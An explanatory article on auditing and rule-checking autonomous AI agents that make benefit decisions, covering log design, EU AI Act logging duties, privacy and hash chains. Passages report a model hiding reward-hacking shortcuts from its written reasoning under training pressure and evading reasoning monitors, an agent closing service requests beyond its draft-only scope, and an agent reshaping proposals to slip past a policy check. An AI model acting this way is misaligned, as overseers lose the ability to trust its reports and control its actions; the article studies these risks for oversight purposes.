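# Auditability and Protocol-Based Validation of Autonomous Administrative AI

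## Autonomous administrative AI and the case for recording and checking its decisions

Autonomous administrative AI consists of AI agents that make and carry out administrative decisions themselves, within limits that people set. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on other computer systems. Many current agents run on a large language model. Such an agent might read a benefit application, look up the applicant's income, refuse the claim and send the letter without any official looking at the case.

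Proposals for governing these systems rely on two safeguards. The first is auditability, which means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for others to reconstruct and judge its actions. The second is protocol-based validation, an automatic check outside the agent that compares each proposed action with written rules before it takes effect. The record should let people find and correct bad decisions, and the check should prevent many of them.

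Governments are already planning for such agents. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Austria's procedural code has required a human to approve every decision, but a draft law would permit fully automated written decisions, according to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes, *Erläuterungen*. The federal chancellery has followed up with a government bill to amend the same code, as the Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026) shows. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* and *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* report that some officials in the US departments of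 Transportation and Agriculture want to drop human approval for certain tasks. The Government of Canada's more cautious *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends agents mainly for narrow internal work, with public servants making the final decisions.

### Advice, fixed rules and judgement

An administrative decision settles what a particular person or business may have or do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines it legally as a decision by an authorised official, under powers from statute or the Crown's prerogative, that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples that include assessing a benefit application, judging whether someone may enter the country, authorising a drug for sale and opening an investigation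 into a person's conduct. Opening an investigation counts even though it settles nothing by itself, because it changes the position of the person under investigation. Companies make similar decisions, though without statutory powers, when they suspend a supplier or reject an expenses claim.

Benefits are a good area for studying how software affects administrative work. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation (2026)* points out that the people who depend most on correct eligibility decisions are also the least equipped to challenge wrong ones. In a fictional benefits agency, agents make 1,000,000 decisions a year, or about 4,000 every working day, to grant, refuse, suspend or recover payments. One claimant, a tenant who receives housing support, starts a part-time job and writes to the agency to explain that the job will end in six weeks.

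Advisory software would flag the tenant's file and leave the rest to an official. The US Department of Veterans Affairs describes its tools this way. Its acting deputy chief information officer told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. US states are buying similar tools for food aid. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI that scans applications for likely mistakes before benefits go out, because they face federal penalties for making too many payment errors.

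Fixed-rule software would compare the tenant's new wages with the income limit and stop the payment if the wages were higher, regardless of the letter. Benefit systems have long worked this way. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as "hand-coded", meaning that people wrote the decision rules rather than a program learning them from data. When those platforms failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or a policy that the code had distorted. An expert can at least look for such faults by reading the rules, though thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow.

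An agent would read the letter, query the wage register, judge whether six weeks of work amounts to a real change of circumstances, then suspend the payment or leave it alone. Such an agent is less predictable than a formula. The chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration calls agentic AI "nondeterministic" and wants agencies to keep testing and sampling it after launch, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*.

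Lawyers have long cared about the line between rule and judgement. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of that country's law on automated decisions, explains that the general procedural statute allows a fully automated decision only where a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (freedom to choose among lawful outcomes) nor a margin of appreciation (latitude in judging whether a case fits an open-ended legal term). Fixed-rule software can satisfy that test, but an agent that weighs the tenant's letter is quite possibly doing what the statute reserves for officials.

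Whether a system advises or decides depends on what officials do with its advice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer discuss a European Court of Justice ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and landlords. The court treated the score as an automated decision wherever it significantly determines a bank's refusal of credit. One commentator objected that "significant influence" is much harder to prove than the absence of a human, which seems right as a matter of evidence. The court was still responding to a real problem, because an official with too many files and a ranked list will tend to follow the list, which leaves the agency with an autonomous system it did not choose.

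### Sekar's proposal

Sekar (2026), in *Autonomous Administrative Intelligence*, combined the two safeguards in a single design. Aravindh Sekar, of Dakota State University, uses the title phrase to mean the ability of agents to execute, coordinate and adapt administrative decisions within limits that people specify. These decisions include approvals and escalations, in which the agent passes a case to a person with authority to decide it. Sekar distinguishes this from ordinary workflow automation, in which a program follows a procedure that somebody wrote. The agents in Sekar's design detect when a situation needs a decision, evaluate it, and adjust how they evaluate situations with experience.

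The design has three layers. In the strategic control layer, people set goals, policies, risk thresholds and ethical limits; this layer neither learns nor executes anything. In the agentic decision layer, agents propose decisions. The decentralised governance layer checks these proposals against coded rules and authorisation limits, carries out those that pass, and records the outcome in a form that nobody can later change. For this last layer, Sekar has in mind a blockchain, a ledger that several parties share and add to by agreement, so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. A benefits agency that trusts its own archive could use something simpler. The most important feature of the design is that the agent that forms a decision plays no part in approving it.

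Six steps run through the layers. In the tenant's case they would look like this:

1. *Strategic intent.* Managers fix the income limit, the notice period, and the largest sum an agent may recover without asking.
2. *Situation detection.* An agent notices the tenant's new wages.
3. *Decision formation.* The agent settles on suspension, having also had the options of deferring the case or escalating it.
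4. *Protocol-based validation.* A separate program tests the suspension against the rules, for instance by looking for a notice to the tenant in the file.
5. *Organisational action.* The payment stops and the record gains an entry.
6. *Learning and adaptation.* The agent adjusts its future decisions in the light of what followed.

In Sekar's freight example, agents predict that a carrier will miss a service commitment because it lacks capacity. They plan to move the work to other carriers, check the plan against the contracts, carry it out, and learn whether it prevented the service failure.

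Sekar's central proposal is to apply limits before agents act, whereas administrations have traditionally let people act and then audited, reviewed and corrected them. People would step in only when a case crosses a threshold, such as high uncertainty or a conflict between policies. Six propositions set out the expected benefits. Such organisations should take less time than central human administration to get from spotting a problem to executing a validated response (P1). Learning within fixed bounds should keep the agents' behaviour stable (P2). Built-in validation and records should strengthen accountability (P3), and setting limits in advance should align decisions with the organisation's aims better than later monitoring does (P4). Human work should shift from constant supervision to setting intent and handling exceptions (P5), and the organisation should become more resilient (P6).

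The paper is conceptual, and none of these claims has been tested in it. Sekar acknowledges this, offering the propositions for others to examine and leaving simulations, field studies and comparisons to future work. The paper also does not distinguish public bodies from private ones, so applying it to a benefits agency goes beyond anything it argues in detail. Sekar claims only that validation and auditability "mitigate some ethical risks", and adds that legitimate administration also needs institutional authorisation and ways to contest and appeal decisions.

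Steps 4 and 6 deserve more skepticism than the paper gives them. Validation at step 4 can block only the kinds of wrongful decisions that someone wrote a rule against, so whether P4 holds depends on how well people write the rules at step 1. Learning at step 6 needs a signal of success. If the agency counts a refusal as good when nobody disputes it, its agents will learn to refuse people who do not appeal, and every one of those refusals may pass validation at step 4.

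P3 raises a different difficulty. Accountability requires someone to explain and justify conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Sekar writes of moving accountability from individual managers to protocol-based systems, but a ledger can hold only the evidence for it, and someone must still explain and justify the conduct.

### What can go wrong

The risks fall roughly into ethical ones, where a decision wrongs the person it affects, and operational ones, where the organisation fails to control its own system.

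The most obvious ethical risk is an unlawful or biased refusal. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone whose records show more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule mentions no protected group, but it may still discriminate against women on maternity leave because of how their leave appears in the data.

A decision may also arrive without reasons. In 2016 Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had her state-funded care cut from eight hours a day to five, and the only explanation she got was that the nurse's computer had decided it, according to Context's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans*. Incomplete reasons are a problem too, because claimants who don't know which findings were in their favour have a poor basis for an appeal. The inspector general of the US veterans department found 8,000 automated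 pension and fiduciary decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely, FedScoop reports.

That leaves people without redress, because they cannot find anyone with the power to change a wrong decision. Context, citing the watchdog group TechTonic Justice, reports that 40,000 people in Michigan were falsely accused of unemployment-insurance fraud between 2013 and 2015. Claimants accused in this way have to disprove the charge, and they may have neither a lawyer nor their old payslips.

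A tired official's mistake on one file doesn't carry over to the next, but software tends to produce correlated error, in which the same mistake is repeated across many decisions or shared by a decider and its reviewer. Context links a new system in Rhode Island in 2016 to 170,000 people wrongly losing food assistance. At the fictional agency, a fault that affects one decision in a hundred causes 10,000 wrong decisions a year.

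A Government of Canada guide defines automation drift as a gradual shift in a system's behaviour or use until it no longer matches the original design or approved scope. Use can drift even when the software stays the same, for example if staff come to treat its rankings as decisions. The guide illustrates unauthorised action with an agent that should only draft replies to service requests. During a surge of work, the agent begins closing requests because certain reply actions in the ticketing system mark them as resolved. As a result, some clients get incomplete service.

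It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for what an agent does. An outcome results from many small steps over time, often with a model from one company, a platform from another and data from several departments, so there may be no single moment at which a person decided anything. Existing oversight is poorly suited to this. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials in six German agencies and found that compliance teams typically get involved when a project starts or changes, and generally don't continue supervising it after they approve it. Six interviews in one country cannot establish how common this is, but this kind of oversight suits a form or a database far better than an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

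The Arkansas, Michigan and Rhode Island cases predate AI agents, which began to emerge around 2023, so they provide little evidence of how often agents err, but they show what happens to people when an automated refusal is wrong and nobody catches it. There is little evidence on agents themselves, and Rystrøm and colleagues found no evaluation that accurately measures how well they handle administrative tasks. Still, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported in June that American states were increasingly deploying AI in safety-net programmes while advocates saw little evidence of safeguards.

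The ethical and operational groups overlap, since a faulty income formula is an operational problem that also becomes an ethical one when people lose their rent money. The distinction is still useful because the safeguards do not work equally well for both groups. A program can easily test whether an agent had authority to recover a certain sum, but not whether recovering it was fair.

### The argument for audit and the argument for validation

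Both safeguards rest on arguments that proposals seldom spell out. The one for audit starts from the log, the stored record of what a system received, did and produced, in order. An audit is an examination of that evidence against a stated standard, ending in a finding. The argument runs:

1. The system records every consequential action.
2. Examiners can trust the record.
3. Competent examiners look at enough of it.
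4. Their findings lead to correction.

*Therefore wrongful decisions come to light and the agency puts them right.*

"Consequential" has to cover more than the final refusal, because the tenant's case may have gone wrong earlier, for example if the agent looked up the wrong person in the wage register. For the record to be trusted, it should be kept in a system that the agent cannot change, as the Government of Canada wants for logs. It should also be tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect later alterations. Neither measure helps if an entry was false when the system wrote it. Correction requires someone with the authority and the budget to act on a finding, for the tenant and for everyone else in the same position.

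A wrong decision is remedied only if every premise holds for it, so some are missed at each step. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a year, the log captures 90 per cent of them properly, 90 per cent of those entries are reliable, examiners reach and recognise 90 per cent of those, and 90 per cent of the findings lead to a remedy. Only about 66 per cent of the wrong decisions are then remedied (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66), which leaves about 3,400 people without a remedy. Ninety per cent is also far too generous an estimate of the share of cases that examiners will open.

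Examiners do not have to find each victim separately if the victims share a cause. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement (2026)* observes that when a court orders an improvement to an algorithm, the improvement spreads to every case the system handles. One well-chosen finding could therefore fix thousands of future decisions if they all share the fault. The agency still has to identify and reopen past decisions.

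The argument for validation is shorter and more ambitious:

1. Every action passes a check against true facts before it takes effect.
2. The rules in the check express what law and fairness require.
3. Cases that the rules cannot settle reach someone able to decide them.

*Therefore no unlawful or unfair action takes effect.*

The opening premise combines two conditions. Complete mediation means that no relevant action can take effect without passing the check. It fails if an agent can stop a payment through an overlooked route that bypasses the check. Faithful observation means that the facts given to the check are true and complete. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, even if every action must pass the check, the check will still approve a wrongful suspension when a false income figure appears to justify it.

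Whether the premise about rules holds depends heavily on what sort of rule the agency needs. A program can decide a structural rule, such as "no termination without a recorded notice", by comparing recorded fields. A semantic rule, such as "no termination that would be unreasonable", needs judgement about meaning. Much of what makes a benefit decision fair is semantic, so the agency must rely heavily on escalating cases to a person. The person who receives the tenant's case must have the authority to overrule the agent, the time to read the letter, and enough of the file to see why it matters. Escalation also requires some way of first recognising that the case is hard.

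Audit and validation can support each other. An audit finds mistakes after the harm is done. If the agency wrongly suspends the tenant's support in March and an examiner finds the mistake in September, repaying the arrears will not reverse an eviction in June. Validation can prevent such harm, but it covers only what somebody foresaw, and audit findings are one way to discover which rules are missing.

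The check and the log can also fail together. If the wage register credits the tenant with another person's earnings, the suspension passes the check and the log preserves the false figure. If an agent leaves a claim unanswered, the check has no proposed action to examine and the log may have no entry to audit, but the claimant still goes without the money.

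## What a log must contain for a decision to be reconstructed

An outsider can reconstruct a decision from a log only if the entries record the necessary facts and the outsider can connect and trust them. Otherwise, even millions of entries may not show whether an agency treated one claimant lawfully.

People who build agents tend to treat logging, observability, explanation and auditability as the same thing. Observability means that operators can follow what a running system is doing, usually with software that links the log entries for one task into a connected history, called a trace. An explanation is a statement of why a decision came out as it did.

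The tenant's suspension could have each of these properties without the next. Suppose the wage lookup, the agent's decision and the stopped payment each leave an entry on a different server, under different reference numbers. The agency has logged everything, but nobody can follow the case. Engineers then add a common case number and a dashboard. Staff can now watch the agent query the register, call the language model and stop the payment, but they can't see why it did so. Next, the agency has the agent write a reason, and the tenant receives a letter stating that earnings exceed the limit. This explanation may be correct, but a tribunal couldn't verify it, because the log lacks the wage figure the agent received and the version of the rule it applied, and a database administrator could rewrite any entry unnoticed.

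Not every system must reach these levels in order. A fixed-rule program that keeps its inputs and code version can be auditable without any explanation, because an examiner can redo the calculation.

### Five properties behind a verdict

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) begin with the verdict an audit should produce and work back to the evidence it needs. They write a defensible verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c its context, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on one property of the system, which they call a dimension, and they propose two metrics for each dimension.

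| Dimension | Examiner's question | Main metrics | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions with any entry. Record fidelity: average share of the needed fields that those entries preserve | The wage lookup, with the person queried and the figure returned |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases visible in the log. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases | Blocked attempts, retries, any escalation |
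| Policy checkability (ν) | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the log can settle. Audit detection latency: delay before a violation becomes detectable | Notice to the tenant, hardship |
| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered | The lookup agent, the agent that delegated to it, the manager who authorised the task |
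| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. Verification cost: time needed to check the record | Whether someone could have changed the wage figure |

Evidence integrity supports the other four, since an examiner who can't rule out later edits can't rely on any entry.

The metrics come in pairs because a log can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an examiner needs four facts about the wage lookup: whose record the agent requested, for which period, what figure came back, and when. A log that keeps only the period and the time covers the action, but its fidelity for that action is 0.5. The examiner could not tell from this log whether the agent had looked up the wrong person.

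Lifecycle coverage is easier to neglect. A good log keeps blocked and abandoned plans as well as completed actions. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. A log of sent messages would not show that the first attempt was blocked. Similarly, the benefits agency's agent might propose terminating the tenant's support, be blocked because the file contains no notice, and then propose a suspension, which requires no notice. If the log keeps only the proposals that passed, nobody can tell whether the agent had considered the suspension on its merits or was just looking for something the check would allow.

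The share of phases covered can also mislead, because a log that covers nine of ten phases gets the same score whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand. Gap burden therefore measures the length of the missing phase. The framework doesn't resolve whether a human review that is missing from the log never happened or happened without being recorded. Markers for the start and end of each phase would help.

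To assign responsibility, an examiner has to trace an action from the component that performed it back to whoever set the task. For example, one agent may delegate to another, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. If the log records only that call, the examiner can identify the immediate executor but not the agent that started the work. When several agents influence one another, there may be no single chain to trace, and the examiner has to reconstruct the network of influences.

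Nian and colleagues define a system as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the organisation sets for itself. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, measure how well an audit works rather than whether one is possible. They acknowledge that they offer no method for choosing the thresholds. A system can meet a high threshold and still leave an important rule undecidable. If the agency has 20 rules on suspensions and an examiner can settle 19 of them from the log, the decidability rate is 95 per cent, enough to pass a threshold of 90. The remaining rule could still be the one about hardship, which applies to every suspension. The agency also writes the list of rules, so it can improve its score by leaving off those that the log can't settle. An outside examiner would learn more from a list of the undecidable rules than from the rate.

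### One missing field

In its structural form, the hardship rule forbids suspension without a recorded consideration of hardship. The log of the tenant's case has 200 entries, which contain the wage figure, the income limit, the notice, the identity of the agent and the time of every step, but it has no field for whether hardship was considered.

An examiner who applies the rule to a log can reach one of three results: the agency complied, the agency violated the rule, or the log has too little information to decide. Here the log has too little information. It would contain the same 200 entries whether or not the agent looked up the tenant's rent and savings before it stopped the payment, so even the most skilled examiner could not tell from the log whether it did.

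Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a structural rule needs, and K the set of fields that the log preserves across all the steps that bear on the rule. The log can settle the rule only if F ⊆ K. If even one field in F is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable. They concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost immediately from the definition, but it shows that recording more events doesn't help if they all lack the same field. If the fictional agency suspends 50,000 payments a year, all 50,000 are undecidable on hardship because the log was designed without a field the rule needs.

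The definition is slightly too strict, though. Suppose a single rule requires the agency to send notice and consider hardship. If the log reliably shows that the agency sent no notice, the suspension broke the rule whether or not the agency considered hardship. An auditor can therefore find a violation even if the hardship field is missing, although that gap would prevent a finding of compliance. The agency can avoid this problem by splitting the rule into one for notice and one for hardship.

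Undecidable cases can also be mistaken for compliant ones. A dashboard that counts recorded breaches of the hardship rule will show zero, which a manager will probably read as good news. The agency should report the number of undecidable cases separately.

The agency can fix this by adding the field, but it then has to decide what goes in it. If the agent fills in a yes-or-no box, it can write "yes" in every case and satisfy the rule. It would be better to store the evidence: the rent due and the savings, where each figure came from, and a timestamp earlier than the decision. This would show that the agent had the facts when it decided, but not whether it gave them any weight. That is a semantic question, and the framework covers only structural rules. Adding the field also helps only with future cases, because later analysis cannot recover information that was never logged and left no trace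 elsewhere.

### How today's agents measure up

There is little direct evidence on how many agents keep adequate logs. Nian and colleagues approach the question through security. They scanned six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it. The projects included OpenHands and SWE-agent, which write software, and Generative Agents, which simulates human behaviour. The scan produced 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64 per cent concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the language model.

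They reason that poor security undermines evidence. If a tool accepts any input, its record of what the agent did cannot be trusted, and if agents don't authenticate one another, nobody can be sure which of them acted. They present the count as a proxy for auditability and a conservative lower bound.

Calling the 617 findings a "lower bound" seems generous, since only 134 were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it raised 680 findings and then classed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because it had flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose. The six projects may well have a lower false-positive rate, but their findings still need to be checked for false positives before the total means much. None of the findings shows whether a log holds the fields that a rule needs,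 and none of the six projects runs a public service. The scan supports the modest conclusion that developers of well-known agents have often neglected basic protections on which a good record depends.

The same group also tested what an examiner can do when the log is gone, which can easily happen when, for example, staff paste an agent's text into a ticketing system that strips out its origin details. Their method, implicit execution tracing, marks text as an agent generates it. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a set of likely candidates. The method slightly biases these choices according to a secret key, so that a long enough passage carries a statistical trace of the agent that wrote it. An examiner with the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against them, and looks for the points where the writer changes.

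In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84 per cent, and their order scored 0.91 to 0.95 for similarity to the true order. In a separate test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution scored only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, against 0 to 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. A blind guess among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, though the near-zero scores of the alternatives suggest that the measure requires more than naming one agent. Even so, a tribunal could hardly rely on a score this low.

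At best, the method identifies who wrote a passage. It can't establish whether anyone considered hardship, and it doesn't work for an agent that ran without the key. The tests covered accidental damage to the text but not deliberate attempts to erase the trace.

All of this evidence, including a runtime test of a checking tool called Aegis, comes from tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves. They acknowledge this and would welcome independent replication. They also have not done a complete audit, which would measure all five dimensions on one working system.

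### Why a second run may give a different answer

An examiner can rerun a fixed-rule program on the old data and expect the same result, but rerunning an agent often doesn't reproduce the original result, even if the log is accurate and nearly complete.

The model may have changed since the decision was made. Software often requests a model by a general name, and the supplier chooses which dated version to run. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for agents that write software, with separate fields for the model requested and the model used. Both fields are optional, which seems a mistake for administrative work. If the supplier has since withdrawn the old version, an auditor can't run it again even if the log names it.

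A rerun can also reach a different decision by chance. Software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probability the model gives it, and one different token early on can lead the agent to a different tool and a different conclusion. Setting the software to take the most probable token every time reduces the variation, but small differences in arithmetic between machines can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. If the agent would suspend the tenant in 70 runs out of 100, a single rerun has a 30 per cent chance of contradicting the original decision to suspend, even though nothing is wrong with the log. More worryingly, a hundred reruns would show the examiner that two tenants with identical files could get opposite decisions.

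Retrieved data can also change. The employer may have corrected the wage register since March, so a new query could return a figure the agent never saw. Kainan and Hershman let a log cite a document by its location and a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the document does. The digest shows that the document has changed but cannot restore the old text, so for a wage figure it is safest to store the figure itself.

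Delegation multiplies what the log must record, because the case agent may hand the lookup to another agent with its own model, data and randomness. The format has a field that links a session to the one that started it, but this field is also optional. Memory shared between cases needs its own entry because, as Nian and colleagues point out, an agent that serves several users can carry material from one user's task into another's even without an attacker. At the agency, a note about a stranger's job could influence the tenant's case. When several organisations run the agents, whoever coordinates them is best placed to keep the records connected.

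Kainan and Hershman describe a design but do not report on it in operation. Still, the format appears meant to let an examiner read what happened without rerunning it, which is a sensible aim. Replay remains valuable for the parts of the system that follow fixed rules, including the validation check.

### Whether written reasoning records the cause

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Kainan and Hershman include that text among the events to log. In the tenant's case, it might read, "Wages exceed the limit, the letter gives no proof of an end date, suspend." A model can leave out something that affected its decision or mention something that made no difference, so the text may not record the cause of the decision, which is much of what the other entries lack.

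Google found evidence of the first problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well on a task without doing it properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the language of shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

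So the model mentioned shortcuts less often while probably taking more of them. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small, fed into no production model, and didn't involve administrative tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a benefits agent would hide something. The direction of the change matters more. Even before the penalty had much effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

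Google's conclusion was to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. An agency could easily do the opposite with good intentions. If auditors find that the agent's reasoning sometimes mentions a claimant's nationality, the agency might give those cases lower scores when it next trains the agent. The mentions may then disappear while nationality continues to affect decisions, and the agency will have removed its best clue to that influence.

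Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads Google's report as showing that the newer model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has an incentive to, though it then loses some performance on hard tasks. Most benefit claims are not hard in that sense, so that loss gives an agency little protection.

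The agent's written reasoning still belongs in the log, as a lead to follow up. An examiner can test cause more directly by running the agent 100 times on the tenant's file and 100 times on a copy without the tenant's letter. If the agent suspends the payment equally often, the letter probably made little or no difference, even if the agent wrote that it had considered it. This test measures how the agent tends to treat such a file and can't prove what happened in one run in March. It also requires the original model and data, so an agency that wants to use it has to keep both available.

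### The European duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act makes some logging compulsory for high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems that govern access to essential services, as a benefits agent would. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation.

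The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefit decisions, and the appliedAI Institute observes that it gives no specific guidance on what data to record. An agency could therefore argue that a log without a hardship field complies.

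*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes the stricter view that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for compliance where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. This reading of the law is open to dispute, since Article 12 never mentions delegation, but the paper's account of what goes wrong fits well with lifecycle coverage.

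Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name to it, to keep the logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for benefits decisions. If the agency suspends the tenant's support in March and the appeal reaches a tribunal in November, a log kept only for the minimum period will already be gone. Six months is hardly appropriate for an agency whose appeals take a year. Both duties are also limited to logs that the provider or deployer controls, and a company that only supplies the underlying model may hold records that neither of them controls.

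None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes.

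If the fictional agency launches its agent in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, the exemption lets it operate until August 2030 before the Act requires Article 12 logs. At a million decisions a year, the agent would make about 2.7 million decisions in that time. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change in design, which would make the logging duty apply sooner and give the agency a reason to keep an old model.

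### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, an organisation should hold only the personal data that its purpose requires, and only for as long as it requires. A log detailed enough to reconstruct the tenant's case contains wages, rent, savings and a private letter, which may mention a partner's illness or a child. A million such logs would attract thieves and tempt officials to use the data for other purposes.

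The AI Act doesn't resolve the conflict. The German privacy site datenschutz-notizen treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for deletion schedules, but Article 26 allows other law, particularly data-protection law, to override it. An agency therefore has to justify both what it deletes and what it keeps.

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on the design of evidence, and suggest several ways to meet it. The most promising is probably to record only a list of fields drawn from the rules. The proposition about missing fields identifies which fields each rule needs, and so which ones the agency can leave out. If the hardship rule depends on rent and savings, for example, the agency doesn't need to log the tenant's whole bank statement. But an agency that records only what its present rules need may be unable to answer questions that arise later, such as whether its decisions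 involved a form of discrimination that nobody had thought of when it designed the log.

Redaction, which replaces names and other details with placeholders, can hide errors as well as identities. If the agent looked up the wrong person in the wage register, and the log replaces both that person's name and the actual claimant's with "claimant", a reviewer cannot see the mistake. Using a consistent pseudonym for each person would preserve the mismatch, but someone would have to protect the list that links pseudonyms to real people.

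The log could also hold only a cryptographic fingerprint of the tenant's letter while the letter stays in the case file. An examiner could then confirm that the letter in the file is the one the agent received. If the agency has deleted the letter, the fingerprint can't restore it. A plain fingerprint of a short fact, such as a monthly wage, gives little privacy because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all plausible wages and look for a match. To prevent this, the agency would have to combine the fact with a secret random value before computing the fingerprint.

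With encryption and restricted access, the agency keeps the full record and opens it only for an appeal or an audit. This protects the tenant from curious staff and preserves the evidence, but it does not reduce the amount of data held, which is the aim of minimisation. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which of these techniques leaves a record good enough for an audit.

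The conflict is clearest in audits for discrimination, because an examiner can't compare outcomes for disabled and non-disabled claimants without knowing who is disabled. According to Cuatrecasas, the 2026 amendment lets providers and deployers process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so later examiners would have to rely on the agency's account of what it had found.

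## Tamper-evident records and what they prove

A log is poor evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed, even if it holds every field an examiner needs. US crime laboratories have run that risk for decades. Timms reports in *Security flaw placed 30 tears of DNA evidence at risk of hacking* that a systems engineer, Nathan Adams, used Anthropic's Claude to alter a DNA data file, first succeeding after about 45 minutes. In another test, Adams's code merged two people's scans into one file that appeared untouched since 2015, and the analysis software that many labs use raised no warning. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, although it can't stop an insider from making them.

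### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

A hash is a fingerprint of a document or log entry. The same data always give the same hash, changing one digit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, a program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

Suppose the tenant earned €1,100, below an income limit of €1,200, and the agent suspended the payment by mistake. The log has three entries, shown here with invented hashes cut to four characters:

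| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wage register returned €1,100 | none | 7c1a |
| 2 | Agent chose suspension | 7c1a | e90b |
| 3 | Payment stopped | e90b | 42d6 |

An employee later changes €1,100 to €1,300 to hide the mistake. An examiner who recomputes the hash of entry 1 gets, say, b83f instead of 7c1a. The employee could also overwrite the stored hash, but entry 2 would still contain 7c1a. To remove every mismatch, the employee has to recompute all three hashes. This changes the last hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of the original, 42d6, would notice.

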